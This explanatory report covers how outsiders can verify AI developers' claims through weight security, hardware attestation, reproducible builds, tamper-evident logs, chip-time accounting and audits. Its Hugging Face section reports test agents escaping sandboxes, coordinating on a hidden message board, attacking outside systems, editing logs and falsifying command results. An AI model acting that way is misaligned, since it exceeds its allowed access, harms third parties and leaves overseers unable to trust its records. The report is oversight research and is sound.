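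For more dangerous models, such as those that could replace top research teams, Anthropic says adequate security would probably be close to RAND's SL4. It recommends this for the whole industry but says it can't commit to it alone, because less careful developers would then set the pace of AI development. It does promise to delay development if necessary to contain catastrophic risk when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and to match its competitors' protections if all of them have strong ones. Anthropic itself would judge whether either condition holds.

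OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) gives more detail about security measures but less about attackers. For "unreleased model weights" it lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. "Unreleased" presumably means weights that OpenAI hasn't published, which would include those of models it already sells, but a customer would need to confirm this with OpenAI. The framework doesn't specify a RAND level or mention an inventory of copies. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may take other measures too.

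An auditor could check every item on OpenAI's list and still not know which attackers the measures would stop. Anthropic is clearer about which attackers it means to stop, but it is much harder to test whether its defences would stop them. A customer needs the same developer to state both its specific security measures and which attackers they are meant to stop.

### Whether an outsider has confirmed a level

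OpenAI says it undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits and holds an ISO 27001 certificate, two common checks on a company's general security. Neither gives a company a RAND level or shows that no other copy of the weights exists. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some material, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections.

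The RAND-based assessment of both companies, reported in December 2026, addressed the right question. At least for Anthropic, it is an estimate made from outside the company, which Anthropic could dispute by letting an assessor in.

Besides reading documents, an assessor confirming a level would need to hire people about as skilled as the attackers in its definition and see whether they could steal a copy of the weights. Specialist companies could probably imitate a criminal gang well enough to test SL3. For SL5, perhaps only a government could mount a realistic attack, and it might not want to publish the result.

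## Hardware attestation: checking what software is running

Companies also make promises about software, for example that a server deletes every question after answering it, or that it runs the same model that auditors tested. Outsiders can't verify these promises by visiting the building, but many recent processors support attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. A customer can check that statement remotely.

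The company that hosts the bank's assistant in Virginia might say that its servers run a published program that keeps no record of the bank's questions. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that organisations quite often claim to run one program while outsiders suspect them of running another. Attestation could let the bank check which program the servers are running.

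The processor needs a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". It encrypts a program and its data in memory so the host's administrators can't read or alter them. On recent Intel and AMD processors, it can hold a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Nvidia's newer AI chips can join the protected area, so large models can run there too.

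### One attestation, step by step

Attestation combines digital signatures with hashes, which auditors also use to identify a file of weights. A digital signature is a string computed from a message and a secret key. Only the key's holder can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

1. The maker fixes a secret key inside the chip, which is never supposed to leave it.
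2. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software that it loads and stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
3. The bank's computer sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip puts the hashes and the random number into a report and signs it. The program can add information of its own, such as a public key for encrypting messages to it.
5. The bank's computer checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates that links the chip's key to the maker's published key.
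6. The bank's computer compares the hashes with published reference values for the software that the host promised to run.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old report, just as one stops a smuggler from replaying old replies in a location test. If the model runs on an Nvidia AI chip, the bank needs reports on both that chip and the main processor.

The public key in step 4 ties the report to the bank's conversation. Without it, the host could show the bank a genuine report from one server and send the questions to another. If the bank encrypts its questions with that key, only the program described in the report can read them.

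### What a valid report proves

If nobody has extracted the key, a valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly this software when it started and signed the report after the bank sent its number.

The report doesn't prove that the software is safe. If the published program saved every question to disk, its report would be just as valid. An intruder could also exploit a flaw in the program after it loaded without changing the hashes taken at startup.

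A matching hash also doesn't prove that anyone has reviewed the code, only that the server loaded the same file that was published.

The report also covers only one machine. This matters little to the bank, which has encrypted its questions for that machine alone. But a regulator who wants to know that none of a company's 10,000 servers is running a forbidden program would need a report from every server and a reason to believe that the list of servers was complete.

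### From readable code to a trusted hash

A build converts source code, which people can read, into the file that the computer runs. The attestation report contains a hash of the built file, so a reviewer who has read the source code still needs to know that the file was built from that code. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers added malicious code to SolarWinds software during the build, so a review of the source code would have missed it.

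With a reproducible build, anyone can repeat the conversion and get an identical file with the same hash. The Reproducible Builds project sets three conditions. The same source must always give the same result, so the tool can't, for instance, write the current time into the file. The developer must either record the tools it used or fix them in advance. Users must have a way to recreate that setup and compare the results. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that the record of tools is useful even to someone who never repeats the build, because it shows whether the developer used a tool that is now known to be compromised.

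Reproducible builds are achievable for large commercial products. SUSE, which sells a version of the Linux operating system to businesses, made them an official goal for its latest release, and Reproducible Builds (2025) reports that 99.5 percent of the 3,319 packages already had them. AI software has further to go. Much of it is in Python, and Cannon says that Python's main public package library still lacks a defined way to do reproducible builds.

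Old builds also become harder to repeat. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when they came out. Only 83 percent still built, and the rest usually failed because some component had disappeared. Of those that built, 94 percent gave an identical file, which is about 78 percent of the original total. A verifier should therefore repeat the build when a version comes out, or keep copies of all the tools.

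Developers can also build software inside a trusted execution environment. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes a system in which the chip signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the finished file. Recipients can look up the statement in a public log instead of repeating the build, though they have to trust the chip.

The bank must also know which hashes to accept. A dishonest host could build a harmless version for reviewers and a second version that copies one customer's questions. If the bank accepts only hashes on a public list that nobody can quietly edit, the host has to list the second version too, and researchers might notice that it has no matching source code.

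### Why a model needs an identity too

In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, applies this reasoning to AI models. Before a release, a developer may invite outside auditors and publish a safety assessment. Tang objects that no outsider can confirm that the auditors tested the system customers are using, or that the transcript of the tests is complete. The model's name doesn't establish that the two systems are the same, because a developer can change a model and keep its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

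Tang proposes three steps:

- The developer publishes a hash as part of the name of every version it puts into service. Testers could then rerun recorded prompts and compare the replies.
- The safety tests run inside a trusted execution environment, which produces a complete transcript and a signed report.
- The developer deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party, for release under conditions it sets in advance, such as when public models have overtaken it on every risk it tracks. Anyone could then check the old hash and transcript.

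Outsiders can't rebuild Windows without its source code, so Tang's claim that reproducible builds are already the norm for proprietary operating systems is somewhat overstated. Rebuilding is also impractical for a leading model's weights, because the training run is too expensive to repeat just to see whether it produces the same file. A hash identifies the weights but gives reviewers no source code to read. They have to rely on test results for much of what they would learn about ordinary software by reading its code, so it is important to tie those results to the right hash.

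### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a way to do this when the parties don't trust one another. The developer won't show the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't show the developer its test questions because the developer could train the model to pass them. Both must use a cloud company's machines. The design has six security goals.

| Goal | What it means | How the design meets it |
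|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The record identifies the exact model | The chip signs hashes of the weights and the model's code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | The chip also signs hashes of the test program and its questions |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the questions stay secret | Each party encrypts its files so that only the protected environment can read them |
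| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the set-up | A public log holds the hashes and signed records, and anyone can rebuild the software |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session reaches another's | Every session starts with blank memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A user can tell which model wrote a reply | The chip signs a record linking the model, its test result, the prompt and the reply |

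In an optional preparation step, the developer loads an encrypted model into the environment, which compresses it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. For the audit, the developer and the auditor each check the environment's attestation report before uploading their encrypted files. The environment runs the test, releases one overall result, and publishes a signed record of which model and test produced it. When a customer uses the model, a new environment fetches that record and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. The customer gets a signed record with each reply, and could use it to show a regulator a failure that the audit missed.

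The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles, and conversations that might provoke toxic replies. They repeated the tests outside the protected environment, once on the same number of processor cores and once on a machine that cost the same. They also ran the less compressed 16-bit version, unprotected, on an Nvidia L40S chip.

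| | Protected | Same cores, unprotected | Same price, unprotected | Nvidia chip, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Protection roughly doubled the cost and barely changed the scores. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on an ordinary processor, which took almost a minute to write 100 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of the Nvidia chip, but that ratio is for the unprotected run on the same cores. By their own prices, the protected run cost about 48 times as much. They expected a version using protected AI chips to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

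The compression is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the result. The design lets a developer audit the compressed model and serve the original, treating the audit as a good approximation. The compressed model was less accurate in these tests, although other settings caused some of the gap. Customers using the original would have cryptographic proof of a somewhat different model's score. Auditing the exact model the developer serves would be better, and protected AI chips with enough memory make that possible.

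The system also can't show that a test is good. A developer could get a valid signed record for an easy audit, so readers still have to ask who chose the questions and what the score means.

### Attesting how a model was made

Customers may also want evidence about training, for example that a hospital's assistant learned from an approved set of records. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to such claims, called properties. Whenever the system prepares a dataset, trains, adjusts or tests a model, or answers a question, it hashes the inputs and outputs, and the chips sign the result. A verifier can chain these signed results together to learn that a reply came from a certain model adjusted using a certain dataset.

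Training data is often too large for protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the machine's owner controls. If the system hashed the disk once at the start, the owner could swap the data afterwards. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment of use. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. Their solution is to multiply the hashes, since multiplication gives the same answer in any order:

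combined hash = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … (modulo a large prime number)

Each hash includes the record's position in the dataset, so the owner can't substitute one record for another without changing the total.

The tests ran on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Checking data as it came off the disk took about 6 percent of the total time when training a small model, and at most 2.3 percent when fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a conversation of 50 questions, the extra work took 4 to 11 percent of the time. Proving a single answer was much less efficient because the system has to hash the whole model first. For Llama-3.1-8B, that raised the time from 15 seconds to 43. These figures leave out any slowdown from the trusted execution environment, since the comparison runs used one too.

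A record of this kind can show that a training run used the approved data, but it can't rule out that the developer trained another version elsewhere on different data.

### What protection costs on current chips

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how protection affects performance by running the same work with protection on and off on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they also report results unfavorable to the technology.

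| Work | Speed lost to protection |
|---|---|
| Answering users on one chip, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Answering users on four chips, with well-configured software | About 1.5% |
| Answering users on eight chips, with well-configured software | About 3% |
| Answering users on one chip, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The chips calculate at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips themselves. Each command sent to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which lengthened the step from 4.5 milliseconds to about 6.8. Bundling the commands removes most of that delay. Training slows down more because traffic between chips is harder to avoid.

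The loss also varied with reply length. On eight chips, it fell from about 14 percent for replies of 256 tokens to about 1 percent for replies of 2,048.

The overhead of protection is therefore a weak excuse for refusing attestation when a model fits on one server. The eight chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would not fit, though a compressed version would. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure models spread over several servers, but they expect those to be harder to protect. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, judges that current systems are typically not practical for large-scale use of the biggest models.

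### Someone who can touch the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. According to SC Media, they used physical access to a server and cheap off-the-shelf electronics to extract secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD processors. Anyone who holds a chip's attestation key can sign a false report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers, describes how the researchers forged a report with nonsensical hashes that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's protected AI chips, which depend on the main processor's attestation.

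Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning the product was never supposed to stop them. AMD gave the same answer and plans no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers suggested software defences, but these would probably be expensive.

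The makers do fix flaws that an administrator could exploit without opening the machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces repairs for one such flaw. For another, customers can confirm from the attestation report that the server has the repair. AMD has also repaired a flaw that required physical access, which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes as outside its promises, so a flaw that is "out of scope" may still be fixed.

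Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to protect against. Specialists' descriptions of the technology support his complaint. Before the October research, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that memory encryption would thwart even physical attacks. Months after it, Asad and Grunseid still listed people with physical access among those the technology keeps out, although they say they did not test its security. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who used a mathematical tool to verify that their procedure resists forgery, are more careful and state that their analysis excludes physical attacks.

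How much a valid report is worth therefore depends on who might be cheating.

| Who might cheat | Access to the server | What a valid report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A remote intruder | Over the network only | Strong evidence, if the server has the latest repairs |
| A cloud administrator | Over the network, with special rights | Nearly as strong, for the same reason |
| A data-centre technician | Physical, perhaps under supervision | Depends on the locks, cameras and colleagues |
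| The owner of the data centre | Physical, for as long as it likes | Weak without other evidence |

Attestation thus protects a customer against a remote intruder better than it protects a regulator against the machine's owner. Against a remote intruder, a valid report could be enough for the bank, because it can be as strong as the very strict check in the earlier example, which raised a customer's confidence from 60 percent to about 99 percent. But if an owner willing to open its own servers could fake a report 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1, and the same report would raise a regulator's confidence from 60 percent to just 62 percent. These figures are illustrative.

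### Guarded sites and tamper-evident housings

The simplest remedy is to control who has physical access to the servers. A developer could rent machines from a cloud company that has guards and cameras and has no interest in helping the developer cheat. The verifier would also need evidence that the attested machine is in that company's building, which the Proof of Cloud system tries to provide.

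If the cloud company itself might cheat, the servers need protection from their owner. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. A tamper-evident seal is a simple version, but it works only if an inspector returns to check it and the owner can't replace it with a copy.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes giving AI chips a secure enclosure and a processor that monitors how the chip is used and checks this against agreed rules. The design would be open so that outsiders could look for backdoors, and changing the rules would require approval from parties named in advance.

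A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows signs of interference, is enough for checking what a developer has already done, because a developer that opened many chips would expect an inspector to notice. But it can't stop a developer that no longer cares about being caught, so a promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules or take the key.

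Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build new parts into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and best view of the chip's work | Slow, and useless for existing chips |
| Fit new parts to existing hardware | Faster, and less dependent on the chip maker | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Change the firmware, the chip's built-in low-level software | Needs no new parts | Needs the maker's help, and physical attacks can still defeat it |
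| Add software to the server's main processor | Quickest | Relies on the trusted execution environments already there |

They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimate that building the parts into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the maker starts work, because the maker must redesign its chips and developers must then replace the old ones. If work began at the end of 2026, it would finish between about 2030 and 2034. Anyone who needs to check sooner will have to use retrofitted parts, firmware or software.

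A tamper-responsive enclosure would also revive the argument over kill switches. A foreign buyer might accept a chip that signs a random number, but be much more reluctant to buy one that can destroy itself. False alarms would be expensive too, and Petrie and Aarne require them to be rare.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer another kind of evidence, one that doesn't depend on the chip's secrets. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. A developer could use one to prove that a certain model wrote a reply without showing anyone the weights or relying on a chip maker's key. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that producing these proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but that researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

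The same report considers attestation from inside the machines insufficient on its own against a government that controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside measurements such as power consumption. Power readings give a much cruder picture than a signed hash, but nobody can forge them with a key taken from a server.

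## Access logs and computing records

Attestation covers the software a server has loaded, but many promises are about what people and programs did afterwards. A developer that says nobody exported its weights last spring is relying on its access logs, which are records that computers write as events happen. A typical entry gives the time, account, action, file involved and whether the system allowed the action.

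Anyone offered a log as evidence should ask whether somebody could have altered it, whether it is complete, and who reads it.

It also helps to ask who or what uses each account, since an entry for "jlee" identifies a person only if nobody else uses that account. The problem is worse with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 percent treat each agent as a separate account holder. If 50 agents share one key, the log may show that one of them opened a file without showing which.

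### Making changes visible

The simplest way to expose tampering is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

chain hash of entry n = hash(entry n, chain hash of entry n − 1)

If an administrator deletes entry 500, every later chain hash changes. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate those hashes, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest one. A developer could send the latest hash to its auditor every evening, since it is only 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the entries. The administrator would then have less than a day to alter an entry unnoticed.

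A hash chain is slow for checking a single entry, because the auditor needs everything that comes after it. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The computer hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats the step to get two, and then one, called the root.

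To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8. The auditor combines them and compares the result with the root it already holds. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

hashes needed = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. The auditor reads one entry and sees only hashes of the rest, so the developer can answer a specific question without revealing its whole log. Someone could guess a short, predictable entry and check the guess by hashing it, so the developer should add a random string to each entry before hashing. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at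 the end.

A dishonest developer could also keep two logs, each of which would pass every test, and give the auditor the root of one log and the regulator the root of the other. The auditor and the regulator would discover the deception by comparing roots, which is a good reason to publish the root instead of sending it privately.

### Events that never reach the log

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the root hash, but it doesn't show that the entries cover everything that happened. If an engineer copies the weights from a machine that does no logging, the copy won't appear in the log and the proofs for the existing entries will still work. An entry that was false when it was recorded will also pass the check. An intact log is therefore weak evidence if whoever made the commitment decides what the log records.

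Logging can also stop by accident. If the computer writes a "still running" entry every minute, a failure leaves a visible gap.

One remedy for events missing from a log is to record them at a point that whoever made the promise doesn't control. If a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's network equipment can measure how much data leaves them. If the cloud provider made the promise, someone else has to own the recording equipment.

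Another is reconciliation, which means comparing two records that ought to agree.

| Record | What to compare it with | What a mismatch might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weight exports in the developer's log | The cloud provider's count of outgoing data | A copy left without an entry |
| Logins from inside the building | Door records | Somebody used a colleague's account |
| Weights files that the key-holding device unlocked | The developer's list of copies | An unlisted copy is in use |
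| Computing jobs that the developer declared | The chip time available | The chips did undeclared work |

Mismatches often have innocent causes, so they justify an investigation but don't prove a violation. Reconciling the records is useful mainly because it makes cheating harder. To hide an export, a developer has to falsify both its own record and the provider's so that they match.

### Accounting for chip time

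Computing time suits this method because AI chips are expensive and easy to count. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and a verifier wants to account for a 30-day month, or 720 hours:

10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

The developer's declared jobs add up to 6.9 million chip-hours. That leaves 0.3 million, or about 4 percent. If each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the missing time was enough for:

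300,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

The gap is under 1 percent of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's frontier-model law. At the same rate, a secret training run would need about 19 years to reach the threshold. Even if the developer used all its chips only for that run, it would need almost ten months.

The gap is still big enough for smaller training jobs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The missing 300,000 chip-hours could therefore have been used to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Some worrying jobs are far smaller. Retraining a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, perhaps to remove its safeguards, would take only about 42 chip-hours, which no verifier would notice in a gap this large.

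Some of the gap will have innocent causes, such as chips breaking down or sitting idle between jobs. If repair records account for 150,000 chip-hours and the scheduling software shows another 120,000 of idle time, 30,000 remain unexplained. The verifier could check the idle time against power readings, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

A developer that wanted to cheat would do better to overstate the chip time its declared jobs need than to leave a visible gap. It could report that its software gets 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each chip when it really gets 4 × 10¹⁴. The totals would still add up, but the jobs would take only three quarters of the declared time, freeing about 1.7 million chip-hours for secret work, nearly six times the visible gap.

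To catch this, the verifier has to know how long an honest job should take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating this time among the problems researchers still need to solve. It also suggests rerunning parts of declared jobs on trusted machines, which would show whether the developer described the work accurately.

### The Hugging Face break-in

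In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Both companies had records of the break-in, and outside investigators later read many of OpenAI's.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so it relied heavily on isolation. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers with no route to the company's internal systems or the public internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another.

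Both kinds of isolation failed. The agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

People at OpenAI had seen warnings well before that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later.

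If an outsider had asked OpenAI in June whether it monitored its test systems, the truthful answer would have been yes. More useful questions would have been who receives the alerts, what those people must do in response, and whether they can stop a test.

The two companies later connected the events by comparing records. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while following up a new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on an outside service. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name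 of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

A stray credential alone could have had many explanations, but two unrelated incidents would have been very unlikely to share the credentials, the server name and the account. Reconciliation is especially persuasive here because each company had gathered its evidence before it knew what the other had.

### What METR could read

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for whatever they wanted to see.

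METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the first set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages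 to the exact action that had produced them, and probably identified the agent behind six more. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent.

The first 285 transcripts were genuine, and the investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had edited them. Someone who checked only for tampering would have found no problem, even though most of the activity was missing.

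Some agents had also edited logs on the machines where they were working, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because a separate mechanism had recorded those. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, however, agents had falsified the results of some of their commands, so that mechanism recorded the false results. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

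### What METR could not check

The investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and addressed seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. It didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, any attacks on unrelated targets, or the quality of OpenAI's response.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so the agents could have deleted messages before the copy was made. METR saw only failed attempts to delete messages and thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the board in an important way. If OpenAI had sent the board's root hash to an outsider every hour, investigators could have determined whether anything posted before the agents gained that access had been changed or deleted.

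Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. It would be sensible for future investigators to have a different company's model read at least a sample of the same transcripts.

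As with Anthropic's 2025 risk report, the company could remove non-public information from the published version, and the investigators could say whether they thought it had removed anything important.

The records are strong evidence that agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face, because many separate messages and transcripts agree and Hugging Face also observed the attack. They are much weaker evidence for negative claims, such as OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect its customers' data. That may well be true, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but METR didn't examine the question. California, which sued OpenAI over the attack in November, may be able to demand records that METR could only request.

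### When rival states check each other

OpenAI cooperated with its investigators and twice invited them back for more data. But a government secretly breaking an agreement would have a strong reason to mislead foreign inspectors, and could order its companies to help.

Baker and colleagues examine how states could verify rules on AI in these conditions. One such rule might require developers to test every leading model for its usefulness in building weapons before they release it widely. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it divides the problem into four tasks:

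- confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the work that the state described
- confirm that those models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires
- account for all the computing time in known data centres
- look for data centres, or large scattered groups of chips, that the state has hidden

Reconciling 7.2 million chip-hours is an example of the third task. It doesn't help with the fourth, because nobody can reconcile the records of a building they don't know about.

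For these tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They argue that each could provide meaningful evidence on its own if states built it fully, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it adds | What isn't ready |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The closest view of the work, because the chips themselves log traces of it | Openly designed and well-tested features that rivals would trust. States may have to replace insecure chips |
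| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips and look for work that nobody declared | Suitable taps, and a reliable way to show that the traffic came only from the declared job |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use give an estimate of total work, while trusted chips rerun parts of declared jobs | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests that catch code and data designed to fool a rerun |
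| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre | Little new technology needed, but the results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers can expose a false account | Little new technology needed, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can work without the other state's permission | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

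The network taps and sensors use the same two remedies as an ordinary company audit. A tap records events at a point that the inspected state doesn't fully control, and a power meter provides a second record to compare with the declared computing jobs. The chip features are closer to attestation and, like it, are weak against an owner who can open the machines.

None of the three technical layers is ready to use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states could get around these layers until engineers make substantial progress. Many of the devices don't exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to defeat them.

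The six layers are also not fully independent. If three layers each had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But the taps and the sensors would probably both rely on small clusters of trusted computers to analyse the data they collect. A state that secretly compromised those clusters could defeat both layers at once.

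States could start much sooner on the layers that depend on people. If 50 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. If only five people know, it falls to about 10 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume that each person decides independently. But a government that threatened its engineers' families could silence most of them at once, so a programme would need a safe way to report and protection for anyone who used it.

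Beyond the risk of exposing secrets, Baker and colleagues warn that inspection on this scale could slow research and concentrate power in whoever runs the system, so they would exempt small projects. If a mechanism could also be used to punish a violator, for example by shutting down chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

A state could still turn the inspectors away or claim that its records had been lost. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear agreements, under which other states may presume that a country refusing to cooperate has something to hide. An AI agreement could go further and make the refusal a violation. Other states could then respond without waiting for inspectors to prove what was in the missing records.

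## Third-party audits and how to read them

Most people who rely on a developer's logs will never read them. A bank or a regulator is more likely to get an auditor's report, or only a summary of one. More of these reports are coming. Leading US developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). An Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

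Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The definition doesn't specify how thorough the examination must be, so an "independent audit" may be a three-week test of a chatbot or a year of work inside the company by a team of specialists.

### Seven questions for any audit report

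1. What was in scope? The report should list the systems, sites and risks that the auditor examined, and give reasons for leaving others out.
2. What access did the auditor have? Using the public product, reading documents that the company picked out, and searching the company's own systems are very different things.
3. Over what period? The reader needs both the dates when the auditor worked and the dates that the evidence covers.
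4. Against which standard? It may be a law, an industry standard or the company's own policy. A company with a lax policy can follow it perfectly.
5. Who chose and paid the auditor?
6. Who could edit the findings? This includes anyone who could block publication or walk away before it.
7. When does the result expire? The report should give a date, or name the changes that would make the result out of date.

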